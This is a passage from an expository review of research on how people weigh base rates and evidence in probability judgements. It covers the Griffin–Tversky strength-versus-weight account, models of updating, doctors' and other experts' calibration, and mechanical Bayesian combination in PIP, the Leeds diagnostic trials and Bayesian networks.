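Griffin and Tversky proposed that people start from the *strength* of the evidence (how extreme it looks) and then adjust too little for its *weight* (how much of it there is or how reliable it is). A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength and low weight.

With chips, strength is the proportion of red and weight is the sample size. In a 1972 study, Kahneman and Tversky described two decks of cards, one with a certain mark on two-thirds of its cards and the other with the mark on one-third. People judged the probability that a sample with two-thirds of its cards marked came from the mostly marked deck. The correct answer is 80% for a sample of 6, 94% for 12 and more than 99.999% for 60. The median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%.

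Only the surplus of marked over unmarked cards matters, and this equals the sample size multiplied by the surplus as a share of the sample. Griffin and Tversky used that fact to estimate how much people respond to each:

log(log posterior odds) = constant + α₁ × log(surplus ÷ sample size) + α₂ × log(sample size)

Bayes' rule requires both coefficients to be 1. They reported 0.81 for strength and 0.31 for weight. Benjamin could not reproduce these figures from their published medians. He got 1.02 and 0.17, but the conclusion is the same. In the experiments he pooled, the coefficients were 0.85 and 0.41.

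Griffin and Tversky thought this could explain why people are sometimes overconfident and sometimes conservative. Their participants overreacted to samples of 3 and 5 and underreacted to samples of 9 or more. The overreaction is less reliable than the underreaction. It isn't typical of other experiments with small samples, and when Constantinos Antoniou and colleagues repeated the study with better incentives and accounted for people's attitudes to risk, they found underreaction at every sample size.

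On this account, people neglect the base rate because it is part of the weight of the evidence and doesn't affect how extreme the evidence looks. They neglect how well the evidence fits the rival hypothesis for the same reason. In another of Griffin and Tversky's experiments, people saw 7 successes in 12 attempts and judged how likely it was that the success rate was 60% rather than a specified lower figure. When the alternative was 50%, their median answer was 55%, close to the correct 54%. When the alternative was 25%, the correct answer rose to 95%, but their median rose only to 60%. They had checked how well the results fitted 60% and hardly considered how badly they fitted 25%. An expert who judges a likelihood ratio this way will get it wrong, because the ratio compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis.

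### Weak evidence and strong evidence

In every experiment in Benjamin's review that used one item of symmetric evidence, the evidence pointed to the correct hypothesis at least 60% of the time. Augenblick and colleagues suspected that this had made conservatism look more general than it is. They showed 500 people one card from a deck that was equally likely to be green or purple. They varied the mix of suits in the decks so that the card pointed to the correct deck between about 50.5% and 95% of the time.

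If S is the size of the log likelihood ratio, people's answers implied a perceived strength of about

0.88 × S^0.76

The exponent below 1 means that perceived strength varies less than true strength. People therefore overreact to weak evidence, such as a card that is right less than 64% of the time, and underreact to stronger evidence. According to the formula, a card that should take someone from 50% to 90% takes them to only 83%, and one that should take them from 50% to 51% takes them to 52%. In the second case, people treat the evidence as almost twice as strong as it is, but the error is only one percentage point. Such errors matter when someone combines many weak pieces of evidence.

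This may explain some of the disagreement between laboratories. The informative evidence in *Fooling Yourself* was 1.5 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, equivalent to a card that is right 60% of the time. That is below 64%, so Augenblick and colleagues would expect people to overreact to it.

The researchers found the same pattern outside card problems. Basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning before and after a shot, and the researchers compared these estimates with those from a calculator based on past games. A basket in the first quarter barely changes a team's chance of winning, and fans overreacted to it. They underreacted to baskets in the fourth quarter, which matter much more. Prices in betting and financial markets also moved too much when the outcome was far off. Close to the outcome this excess disappeared, and in some cases prices moved too little.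 The market evidence is less direct because nobody knows how strong the news was, so the researchers used the time remaining as a stand-in.

How much people react to evidence depends on the question they are asked, as well as on how strong the evidence is. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information and asked two kinds of question. People reacted too little to it when they judged what state the world was in, and too much when they forecast what would happen next. So no single pair of weights for base rates and evidence can describe a person, even for a given piece of evidence.

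### Models of how people reach their answers

The weights only describe people's errors. Researchers have proposed several models to explain the errors, and some answer Gigerenzer's complaint that representativeness was too vague to test.

#### Representativeness as a ratio

The economists Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer, Pedro Bordalo and their co-authors define a trait as representative of a group if it is more common there than in a comparison group:

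representativeness = P(trait | group) ÷ P(trait | comparison group)

Tversky and Kahneman had already found evidence for this idea. Of the students they asked, 65% said that divorcing more than four times was more representative of Hollywood actresses than voting Democratic. Yet 83% of another group said that more actresses vote Democratic than have divorced that often. Repeated divorce is rare among actresses, but much rarer among other women.

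In the model, representative traits come to mind more easily, so people overestimate how common they are. One version multiplies each trait's true frequency in the group by its representativeness raised to a power θ, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If Steve's description fits 40% of librarians and 10% of farmers, a person with θ = 1 will believe that it fits 80% of librarians and 2% of farmers, which raises the likelihood ratio from 4 to 44. Even if they use the base rate correctly, they will put the chance that Steve is a librarian at 69% instead of 17%. The error is in the likelihoods, so stating the base rate more clearly won't correct it, even though the result looks like base-rate neglect.

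Gennaioli and Shleifer's original version also predicts the Linda error. In the model, people judging the probability that Linda is a bank teller picture a typical bank teller, who isn't a feminist, and forget the feminist ones. "Feminist bank teller" reminds them of that group, so that description seems more probable. The model still needs a comparison group, and a researcher who can choose it after seeing the results has some of the freedom that Gigerenzer objected to.

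Chen Zhao's model of 2018 treats resemblance differently, as a compromise between the two conditional probabilities that people confuse:

similarity = P(H|E)^a × P(E|H)^(1−a)

The ratio of one hypothesis's similarity to its rival's equals the likelihood ratio times the prior odds raised to the power a. This is the weighted form of Bayes' rule with b = 1, so someone who judges by this kind of resemblance will neglect the base rate. If a = 0, only P(E|H) is left, and the person commits the inverse fallacy.

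#### Selective attention

People may instead notice only some features of a problem, as in a model that Bordalo and colleagues developed in 2023. In the cab problem, one person might look only at the base rate, another only at the witness and a third at both, so answers should cluster rather than spread smoothly around an average. Changing the wording can move people from one cluster to another even when the correct answer stays the same.

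Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, combine limited attention with imprecise thinking. In their model, people form a simplified picture from the most noticeable features and then process it inexactly. The model predicts overreaction when the environment is complex.

#### Noise

Another possibility is that people reason correctly from noisy material. In a model by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts (2014), people estimate a probability by recalling cases, and misread each case with probability d. If the true probability is p, their average estimate is

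(1 − 2d) × p + d

This pulls every estimate towards 50%. For any two events, P(A) + P(B) should equal P(A and B) + P(A or B). The model predicts that people's average estimates will obey this rule even when each one is biased, because the noise shifts both sides by the same amount. Costello and Watts found that the averages came close to obeying it.

#### Uncertainty about one's own answer

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) proposed that people know their calculation may be wrong and move their answer towards a safe default. If the default is 50%, the correct log odds shrink by some factor, so the weights on the base rate (a) and the evidence (b) fall equally. If the default is the stated base rate, only b falls. Augenblick and colleagues adapted this idea by assuming that their participants know which way the evidence points but not how far to move. They therefore shift towards the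 answer that evidence of middling strength would justify, rather than towards no change, and so overreact to weak evidence.

### What separates the models

Griffin and Tversky showed people samples of 3 out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17. Each sample had three more results one way than the other, so the correct answer was always 77%, but the median answers became less extreme as the samples grew. This contradicts any model in which people work out the correct answer and then distort it, whether through noise or caution, because such a model implies that problems with the same correct answer will get the same response. Simple noise also can't turn a correct 41% into an average of 80%, because it never moves an average past 50%.

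The answers to the cab problem fit selective attention better, because many people gave exactly 80% and few came near 41%. In the card experiments, where the proportions were awkward numbers such as 202 out of 337, answers varied smoothly, as they would if people were roughly estimating strength. Each model may be right for different problems, depending on whether the problem includes a convenient number to repeat.

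The most direct support is for the idea that people shade their judgments of evidence strength towards the middle, since it predicted overreaction in a range that earlier experiments had hardly tested. The effect was larger in the early rounds, among people whose answers were more erratic, and among people who did worse on a short test of whether they check their first intuition. It was also larger among people who said they were less sure of their answers, though this result was weaker. A dislike of saying "50%" can't explain the overreaction, because 96% of people gave exactly that answer when a card carried no information.

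None of these results rules out representativeness as a ratio, which concerns stereotypes and remembered groups. It can distort little when an experiment states the likelihoods, so it is most relevant when people have to supply the likelihoods themselves.

### Money and feedback

Paying people doesn't remove base-rate neglect, because those who don't see that the base rate is relevant won't discover it by trying harder. Enke and colleagues tested this in Nairobi with more than 1,200 students, some of whom could earn over a month's income for good answers. Students spent about 40% longer on the problems when the stakes were high, but their performance on base-rate problems and three other kinds of reasoning task improved slightly or not at all. In Benjamin's averages, too, the weight on the prior was no higher in experiments that paid for accuracy.

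Feedback helps more, but slowly. *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) used the numbers of the cab problem in a neutral setting. Participants answered the same question for 200 rounds, learned the true outcome after each one, and had a record of all past outcomes on screen. Their average answer after positive evidence fell from 64% to 54%, still far above the correct 41%. Assuming they weighted the evidence correctly, their weight on the prior rose from about 0.5 to 0.7.

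A comparison group saw only the outcomes, without being told the prior or the accuracy of the evidence. Its average answer after 200 rounds was 46%, which was better than that of the group that knew both. The difference came from people in the informed group who had ignored the base rate completely in the first round. They seem to have been confident in their answers and paid little attention to the outcomes. When Esponda and colleagues let people fix their answer for all remaining rounds, only half of those who knew the prior and the accuracy watched more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those who didn't.

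Two changes made feedback much more effective. Telling people after the first round that their answer was wrong, without saying why, brought the final average down to 43%. Showing them a running table of how often each outcome had followed each kind of evidence brought it down to 44%, or 41% for people who had never seen the prior and accuracy. These changes require a known correct answer or a long record of outcomes, which analysts who turn to expert judgement often lack.

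Learning the right number for one problem is also different from learning to use base rates. When all the participants received a new problem with a different prior and accuracy, those who had worked with the stated numbers did better than those who had relied on outcomes alone, but still neglected the base rate to some extent. In a 1975 experiment on conservatism, Michael Donnell and DuCharme told people the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and the conservatism disappeared, mostly within the first ten. But these people had learned to give more extreme numbers, so they overreacted when they were then given a kind of problem that untrained people tend to get right.

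## Probabilities given by practising experts

A doctor judges similar cases every day for decades, so practice might correct errors that persist in experiments, where participants usually see a problem for the first time. Like the person judging Steve, a doctor who gives a wrong probability may have combined her numbers incorrectly or started from a wrong base rate.

### Combining numbers that someone else supplies

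Ward Casscells, Arno Schoenberger and Thomas Graboys ran the Harvard Medical School study mentioned earlier, about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. In 1978 they asked 20 medical students, 20 junior doctors and 20 senior doctors how likely it was that a person who tested positive had the disease. Only 11 of the 60 gave the correct answer, 2%, and 27 said 95%.

Arjun Manrai and colleagues repeated the question at a Boston-area hospital and published the results in 2014. Greenspun (2015), in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, a blog post named after their paper, reports that 14 of 61 respondents gave the correct answer, 2%, while 27 answered 95%. The share of correct answers rose from 18% in the earlier study to 23%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* adds that interns and residents did no better than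 the others, and that the test would give about 50 false positives for each true positive.

Two larger surveys have since included the same problem. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, interviewed 414 family physicians in Istanbul. The median answer in both surveys was 95%. Among the 290 American doctors still in training, at least half answered exactly 95%.

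As in the cab problem, two different mistakes lead to the same answer. Someone who ignores the base rate will answer 95%, and so will someone who thinks that a test with a 5% false positive rate gives the right result 95% of the time.

A second question in both surveys helps to separate the two. It asked for the chance that a person with a *negative* result has the disease. Since the test never misses a case, the answer is zero whatever the base rate, and a person whose only mistake was to ignore the base rate would get it right. The median answer was 5% in both countries. Some respondents may have been reluctant to write zero, but many seem to have taken 5% as the chance that any result is wrong. Reminding them of the base rate wouldn't correct this misunderstanding of the test.

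Results from the mammography problem support the same conclusion. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* reports that 95% of the physicians in David Eddy's original study gave an answer about ten times too high. The correct answer is about 8%, so their answers were close to 80%, the test's sensitivity. Ignoring the base rate would have given 89%. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* also describes clinicians confusing the test's sensitivity with the probability of cancer given a positive result, and cites a success rate of only 10% when Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave clinicians the information as probabilities.

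### Starting from the wrong base rate

Doctors in a clinic seldom have the prevalence of a disease in front of them, so they have to estimate it. Morgan and colleagues tested such estimates with four short cases. One described a 45-year-old woman at an annual visit, with no symptoms of breast cancer and no particular risk factors. For each case, practitioners estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the correct ranges from published research.

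The table gives the median estimates. Its last two columns compare likelihood ratios for a positive result. The researchers calculated the practitioners' ratios by dividing each practitioner's odds after the test by their odds before it.

| Condition and test | Estimate before test | Evidence | Estimate after positive | Evidence | Implied likelihood ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
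| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% | 44 | 13–33 |
| Cardiac ischaemia, stress test | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% | 21 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% | 9 | 9 |

Morgan and colleagues describe the estimates as 2 to 10 times too high, although their median for breast cancer before the test is about 20 times too high. They attribute most of the error to the estimates before testing, and the breast cancer figures support this. A doctor who started from a probability of 5% and interpreted the mammogram correctly would end up between 41% and 63%, a range that includes the median answer. If she started from 0.25% and used the exaggerated likelihood ratio of 44, she would reach only 10%.

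A positive stress test should raise a doctor's estimate from 10% to about 20%, but the median answer was 70%. In this case, practitioners also treated the test as far more informative than it is. They made the opposite mistake with negative mammograms. Their median estimate was 5% before the test and stayed at 5% afterwards, when it should have fallen to about 1% or less.

Family physicians in Istanbul made larger errors. Their median estimate for breast cancer before a mammogram was 10%, compared with 0.2% according to the evidence. They also overestimated cervical cancer (5%, compared with 0.01%) and colorectal cancer (5%, compared with 0.06%). But they often revised the odds by about the right factor. For colorectal cancer, a positive stool test raised the median estimate from 5% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by 12.7. According to the evidence, the probability should rise from 0.06%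 to 0.74%, which multiplies the odds by 12.4.

This agreement may be a coincidence. The doctors' median estimate of the chance of cancer after a positive test was 50% for both breast and cervical cancer, although the evidence gives figures of up to 8.7% for breast cancer and 0.14% for cervical cancer. Some doctors may have written 50% to mean that they couldn't tell. But their starting figures were so high that correct arithmetic would still have given wrong answers. Knowing the prevalence is also a separate skill from calculating with it. In a test of statistical literacy for American obstetrician-gynaecologists, 49% could work out what a positive mammogram means, but only 19% correctly estimated how many American women had cancer.

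The cancer results are the most trustworthy, because the patients had no symptoms and the correct answer depends mainly on how common the disease is. For infections, the answer depends more on how researchers read the case and the literature. Ataç and colleagues put the probability of pneumonia after a positive X-ray at 6.2%, while Morgan and colleagues put it at 46–65% for a different patient. The Istanbul figure for COVID-19 after a negative test, 0.04%, can't be right unless the test misses only a few infections in 10,000. The American patient with a suspected urinary infection had bacteria in his urine but no symptoms, which doctors used to be more willing to call an infection, so some of the disagreement about him may be over the definition.

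### Why the estimates are too high

Representativeness could explain the answers about pneumonia, because the patient had a fever, a productive cough and reduced breath sounds on one side of the chest, and so closely resembled a typical case. Representativeness can't explain the estimates for screening, because a healthy woman at an annual visit doesn't resemble a cancer patient. The doctor also has no description to distract her from the base rate, which suggests that she has the wrong base rate in mind.

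Doctors may also overestimate probabilities because they fear missing a disease. Ataç and colleagues suggest that they give screening tests extra weight for this reason. That fear can justify acting on a small probability. If leaving pneumonia untreated is nine times as bad as giving antibiotics needlessly, a doctor should treat whenever the probability is above 10%. In the American survey, 72.5% of practitioners would have given antibiotics even after a negative X-ray, when the chance of pneumonia based on the evidence was 10–19%. That decision may have been sensible, although the median practitioner put the probability at 50%. A doctor may already have allowed for the harm of a mistake in the probability she gives, and an analyst who uses it may then allow for that harm again.

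Doctors may also be answering for the patients they usually see. Many of the Americans worked in teaching hospitals, where serious disease is more common than in the general population, so their estimates may have fit those patients better. Memory can exaggerate this effect, because doctors remember a missed cancer longer than they remember normal results. But family physicians in Istanbul care for ordinary registered populations, averaging about 3,400 people each, and their estimates for breast cancer were even higher than the Americans'.

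Nobody can learn a very small probability from experience on that scale. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a list of 3,400 patients would contain less than one case of cervical cancer on average, so a doctor can't tell from her patients whether the true figure is 0.01% or 0.03%. She would have to look it up, but Ataç and colleagues say that the doctors they interviewed usually don't have access to up-to-date prevalence figures.

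Small percentages are unfamiliar too. People who answer in whole numbers can't give an answer between zero and 1%, and 1% is 100 times too high for cervical cancer. A doctor who writes 5% may only mean "unlikely", which would also explain why the median for breast cancer was the same before and after a negative mammogram. One American participant said estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". An earlier study cited by Morgan and colleagues found that only 10% of practitioners went on to reason with probabilities after recognising a pattern.

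Neither survey tested these explanations against each other, but both offer some evidence that published figures help. The American estimates before testing were most accurate for heart disease, for which risk calculators exist, and the Istanbul estimates were most accurate for COVID-19, on which the health ministry had issued regular guidance. The COVID-19 comparison is weak, however, because the correct probability before the test was about 50%, so no estimate could be more than about twice the correct value.

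### Calibration in different professions

The surveys used invented patients, whereas calibration studies compare experts' probabilities with what happened in real cases. In 2002 Derek Koehler, Lyle Brenner and Dale Griffin reviewed calibration studies of physicians, weather forecasters, lawyers and others. (Derek Koehler is not the Jonathan Koehler who reviewed the research on base rates.) They found that the direction of the error depends on the base rate of the event and how well the available evidence predicts it.

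Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, describe how experts tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and underestimate that of common ones. Experts' probabilities are too close to 0% or 100% when the evidence is weak, and not close enough when it is strong.

An expert can make all four errors through one habit, such as saying 80% whenever a case looks promising, whatever her field.

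| Base rate | Likelihood ratio of a promising case | Correct probability | Her answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 80% | 80% | None |
| 10% | 4 | 31% | 80% | Too high |
| 90% | 4 | 97% | 80% | Too low |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% | 80% | Too extreme |
| 50% | 20 | 95% | 80% | Not extreme enough |

Koehler and his colleagues call this *case-based judgement*, because the probability reflects only the judge's impression of the case. In their formal model, random support theory, the judged odds are the support for one hypothesis divided by the support for its rival, and both vary randomly from case to case. One parameter describes how far the judge favours a hypothesis in general, and another describes how extreme her judgements are. To be calibrated, she must match the first to the base rate and the second to the quality of the evidence. A case-based judge adjusts them too little when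 the base rate or the quality of the evidence changes.

The best-known contrast is between doctors and weather forecasters. The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* quotes a book's summary of two studies. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained almost 90% of the time, but when doctors gave a 90% chance of pneumonia, only about 15% of the patients had it. Neglecting the base rate could produce a gap that large. If 2% of the patients had pneumonia, and the doctors judged the symptoms correctly but started from even odds instead of 2%, about 15% of the patients they rated at 90% would have it.

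Weather forecasters have several advantages unrelated to reasoning ability. In many places rain is neither very rare nor very common, and the evidence for the next day's weather is good. Forecasters also have long records of how often it rains, and computer forecasts that already take those records into account. A case-based judge would therefore make much smaller errors in forecasting rain than in diagnosing pneumonia. By the same reasoning, forecasters should find it harder to stay calibrated on rare events that are difficult to predict.

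Lawyers do worse. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers for the minimum result they hoped to achieve in a case and their chance of achieving it, then compared the answers with the outcomes. The lawyers were overconfident, and those with more years of practice were no better calibrated. Asking some of them to think of reasons they might fail didn't improve their calibration. Since lawyers set their own targets and argue for one side, wishful thinking may matter as much here as any neglect of base rates.

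The more recent survey of security officials from NATO and partner countries also fits the theory. The officials' quick answers were too extreme in both directions, as the theory predicts for people with weak evidence.

### Experts who know the base rate

In most of these fields it is hard to tell whether the experts lacked the base rate or failed to use it. Åstebro and Koehler's own study is more informative. They followed up 559 inventions that analysts at the Canadian Innovation Centre had assessed between 1989 and 1993. An analyst spent five to seven hours on each invention and scored it on 37 features, such as technical flaws. The analyst also gave it an overall grade from A to E, which colleagues then discussed. Only 60 of the inventions, or 11%, reached the market.

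The grades ranked the inventions well. Of those graded A, 71% reached the market, compared with 24% of the Bs, 20% of the Cs, 4% of the Ds and 1% of the Es. But 103 of the 148 inventions graded A, B or C failed, and Åstebro and Koehler counted those grades as predictions of success. The senior analyst had a fair idea of the base rate, since before seeing any figures he had expected fewer than 10% of inventions to succeed commercially.

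The analysts gave grades rather than probabilities, so how miscalibrated they were depends on what probability one assigns to a C. A C meant that an inventor could go ahead on a modest scale, which is reasonable advice even when the chance of success is 20%. The grades may also have influenced the outcomes, since an inventor whose idea gets an E may give up. The study is therefore better evidence that experts can rank cases accurately than that they neglect a base rate they know. The ranking is still useful to someone building a model, who can estimate the probability for each grade from records of past outcomes.

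The centre had such records, but its analysts searched the large library of old assessments for a few inventions similar to the new one instead of calculating how often inventions of that kind had succeeded. They learned about outcomes mainly from newspaper cuttings, which are more likely to report a success than a failure.

### What a profession's feedback teaches

A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and gets hundreds of these results a year. The inventions took about a year and a half to reach the market, if they reached it at all. Doctors often don't learn how a case ended, and what they do learn can mislead them. Nearly all the practitioners in the American survey would prescribe antibiotics after a positive chest X-ray. A patient who has only a viral infection will usually recover anyway, and the recovery will look like proof that the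 diagnosis and treatment were right.

This may be why time in practice made so little difference to doctors' estimates. In the American survey, the trainees had a median of 1.5 years' experience and the other practitioners had a median of 11, but both groups put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 50% or more. In Istanbul, specialists' estimates were slightly closer to the evidence than general practitioners' on several questions, but were still far from it.

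Prompt, accurate feedback doesn't guarantee good probabilities either. *A Case-Based Model of Probability and Pricing Judgments* (Brenner, Griffin and Koehler, 2012) describes a simulated stock market in which people see four figures about a company's sales and costs, predict whether its share price will rise, and then learn the outcome. In an earlier experiment of this type, which paid people for being well calibrated, participants learned the base rate of price rises accurately. Yet when they judged a particular company, they adjusted only partly for the base rate and not at all for how well the four figures predicted prices. They had a much weaker memory of that predictive value, which is harder to learn because it requires comparing many cases.

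Forecasting tournaments offer conditions closer to those of weather forecasters. Participants give numerical probabilities for political events, and the organisers score them once the outcome is known. In one three-year tournament with thousands of forecasters, confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3%. Unlike most doctors and lawyers, these forecasters had questions with definite answers and could revise their estimates as news arrived.

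Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave laboratory problems to "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters matched or outperformed the other groups in the study, whereas earlier studies had found that even statisticians, doctors and nurses neglect base rates. This suggests that people who forecast real events accurately also tend to do well on textbook problems. It doesn't show that feedback produced the skill, because the superforecasters were selected for their results and may have reasoned well before they entered the tournaments.

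## Asking people for the parts and letting a machine combine them

An analyst can ask people for the prior and the likelihoods separately, then have a program combine them using Bayes' rule, instead of training people to judge the final probability well. The base rate can't be left out, because Bayes' rule requires a prior.

Suppose that a fault affects 2% of the units a factory makes, and that an alarm sounds for 90% of faulty units and 10% of sound ones. A sounding alarm is just what an engineer expects from a faulty unit, so if she judges by resemblance she will put the chance of a fault near 90%. If she gives the three numbers to a program, it will calculate

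P(fault | alarm) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 16%

But the program can't check whether her numbers are right. If she believes 10% of units are faulty, it will return 50%, which is three times too high even though the arithmetic is correct.

### Probabilistic Information Processing

Ward Edwards proposed this division of labour in the early 1960s and called it Probabilistic Information Processing, or PIP. He meant it to overcome conservatism, which he blamed on people's difficulty in combining evidence. In the military version he described in 1966, one group of staff discards irrelevant sensor reports and puts the rest into a standard form. Experts then estimate likelihood ratios for each report, a computer combines them into running odds, and a senior officer can overrule the result if it is absurd. People also have to list the hypotheses, since the computer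 can't invent any.

Kaplan and Newman (1963), in *A Study in Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP)*, tested the idea on 18 students. The students saw where a series of bombs had landed and had to work out whether the enemy was aiming at military, industrial or civilian targets. In some sessions they estimated the probability of each aim directly. In others they estimated how probable each bomb's landing place was under each aim, and a computer calculated the probability of each aim from those estimates. The computer's probabilities for the true aim were higher than the students' direct estimates and reached their final level sooner. Less accurate bombing made the students' direct estimates worse. But when the same laboratory tried a more complicated version of the task, PIP did slightly worse than direct judgement, according to Edwards.

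Edwards's own main experiment was much larger. He needed experts whose knowledge he could control, so his team taught students an invented history of the world up to 1975 and the workings of three intelligence sources: a missile-warning radar, a spy network and photographic satellites. The students with the best marks in a difficult exam went on to the experiment, and 34 finished it. Each worked through 18 scenarios of 60 reports, comparing five possible conflicts with continued peace. All of them started from odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace over each conflict.

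The students were divided into four groups, but each student worked alone. Each group answered a different question after each report. The last column of the table shows the odds each group would reach on reports that brought the PIP group to 99 to 1 in favour of war.

| Answer after each report | Who combined the reports | Odds of war to peace |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio for that report alone (PIP) | Computer | 99 to 1 |
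| Probability of war, given all reports so far | Student | 4.6 to 1 |
| Odds of war, given all reports so far | Student | 4.0 to 1 |
| Fair price for insurance against the war | Student | 1.9 to 1 |

Edwards designed the insurance question to resemble existing practice, in which a commander looks at the evidence and decides what to do. The groups largely agreed about which hypothesis the evidence favoured, and PIP's final odds correlated at .85 or higher with those of every other group, but they disagreed about how much to revise the odds. Most of the reports carried almost no information, so the difference came from a few informative ones. Out of 5,400 judgements each, PIP students gave a likelihood ratio above 2 about 105 times on average. The other students' revisions implied a ratio that large only 10 to 16 times.

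Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (1968), in *Probabilistic information processing systems*, concluded that PIP was "dramatically" more efficient. But efficiency here meant reaching extreme odds on less evidence, so a group that exaggerated the strength of every report would also have scored well. The experimenters had made up the reports, so nobody could say what the correct odds were. Edwards also doubted that a system should be judged by how much probability it gives to the truth in a single case. Suppose someone draws six chips from a bag that is 70% red, and five are blue. If the bag was equally likely to have been one that is 70% blue, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it is the mostly red bag at 3%. A person who says 45% gives more probability to the truth than one who says 5%, but has made worse use of the evidence.

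Better support comes from a smaller experiment by Edwards's colleague Lawrence Phillips, in which the task had known correct answers. The odds that a computer calculated from people's likelihood ratios were roughly right, though sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough. The odds that people estimated themselves were much too cautious. Neither experiment shows how well people use a base rate, since Edwards gave everyone the same starting odds in the main one. The formula itself ensures that a program will use whatever base rate it receives.

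In the PIP studies, Edwards's team first tried to estimate P(E|H) for all 777 reports they had written, but couldn't because irrelevant detail kept changing the answer. For example, a report that the cake at a diplomatic reception was decorated with candied flowers is more probable than one that specifies candied edelweiss, whether or not war is coming. The extra detail doesn't change the likelihood ratio, so the team asked for ratios from then on.

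A follow-up with 11 of the students tested whether people who estimate likelihood ratios should see the computer's running odds. The final odds of those who saw them moved only 65% as far, on a logarithmic scale, as the odds of those who didn't. Edwards thought the students who saw the running odds were partly choosing their ratios to reach the final odds they wanted, which brought back the caution that PIP was supposed to remove. The groups were very small, but hiding the running odds does no harm, because nobody needs them to judge a likelihood ratio.

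### The Leeds trial

Researchers need cases with known outcomes to find out whether people's numbers are good enough. Tim de Dombal and his colleagues had such cases at the General Infirmary in Leeds, where surgery usually revealed the cause of a patient's acute abdominal pain. Their program applied Bayes' rule to the patient's history and examination to calculate the probability of each of seven diagnoses.

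Such a program needs to know how often each symptom occurs with each disease, and few hospitals had records that showed this. *Subjective probabilities in medical diagnosis* (Gustafson, Edwards and colleagues, 1969) had proposed using physicians' estimates instead. In 1972 the Leeds team tested that proposal on 472 patients, running the same program once with frequencies from 600 real cases and once with estimates from six clinicians.

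*Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis* (Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, 1979), a review of 58 diagnostic systems, reports that the program diagnosed 91.1% of the patients correctly with the real frequencies and 82.2% with the clinicians' estimates. It made 42 wrong diagnoses with the frequencies and 84 with the estimates. The patients and the method of calculation were the same, so the additional errors came from the clinicians' numbers. The two totals don't show whether the base rates or the likelihoods caused more of those errors. They are also weak evidence of how accurate the probabilities were, since a program can put the right disease first and still give it the wrong percentage.

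Two other studies in the review made the same comparison. Birk and colleagues (1974) found that accuracy was 84% with medical records and below 70% with physicians' opinions. In the same study, Bayes' rule and a simpler method that adds up weights for each symptom differed by only 4%, so the source of the numbers mattered much more than the method of combining them. But a 1971 study by Gustafson's group found that physicians' estimates worked as well as records and took less time and money. Later evidence supports the less favourable results. When Haug, Clayton and colleagues (1989) compared the expert estimates in a working diagnostic system with a clinical database, they had to change the priors and other probabilities substantially.

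Frequencies from records can also mislead, because they may not hold outside the place where they were collected. Hasman explains in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that doctors refer different kinds of patients to different hospitals, so the base rates of diseases differ between hospitals. Doctors in different hospitals also understood the same medical terms differently, which changes the likelihoods. The Leeds team had found such disagreements even among its own clinicians, and had dropped the questions that caused most of them.

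Results elsewhere were mixed. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a program for abdominal pain on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases and an amended version in 56% to 62%, while the clinicians were right in 65%. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' rule had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. Yet Hasman cites a study of 16,737 patients in British hospitals in which diagnostic accuracy rose from 45% to 65% when doctors used the Leeds system. Sutton measured the accuracy of the program itself, whereas this study measured the accuracy of doctors using one. Some of the doctors' gain may have come from the system's structured form for recording symptoms, which seemed to improve their diagnoses by itself.

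### Bayesian networks

PIP needs a new judgement every time a report arrives. A Bayesian network stores the judgements in advance, so a program can apply them to any later case. The network is a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities and an arrow from each of its direct causes. In the factory example, an arrow runs from "fault" to "alarm". The table for "fault" contains one number, 2%, and the table for "alarm" contains two, 90% and 10%.

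Most effects have several possible causes. Suppose that power surges also set off the alarm and that they affect 8% of units, faulty or not. The alarm sounds 90% of the time if there is a fault, a surge or both, and 3% of the time if there is neither. For any combination of the three variables,

P(fault, surge, alarm) = P(fault) × P(surge) × P(alarm | fault, surge)

and the program can answer other questions by adding up the combinations that fit what it has been told. The alarm still sounds for about 10% of sound units, so the alarm alone still gives a 16% chance of a fault. If the engineer then learns that there was a surge, the chance falls back to 2%, because the surge would have set off the alarm anyway. If she learns that there was no surge, it rises to 38%. Nobody had to estimate any of these answers.

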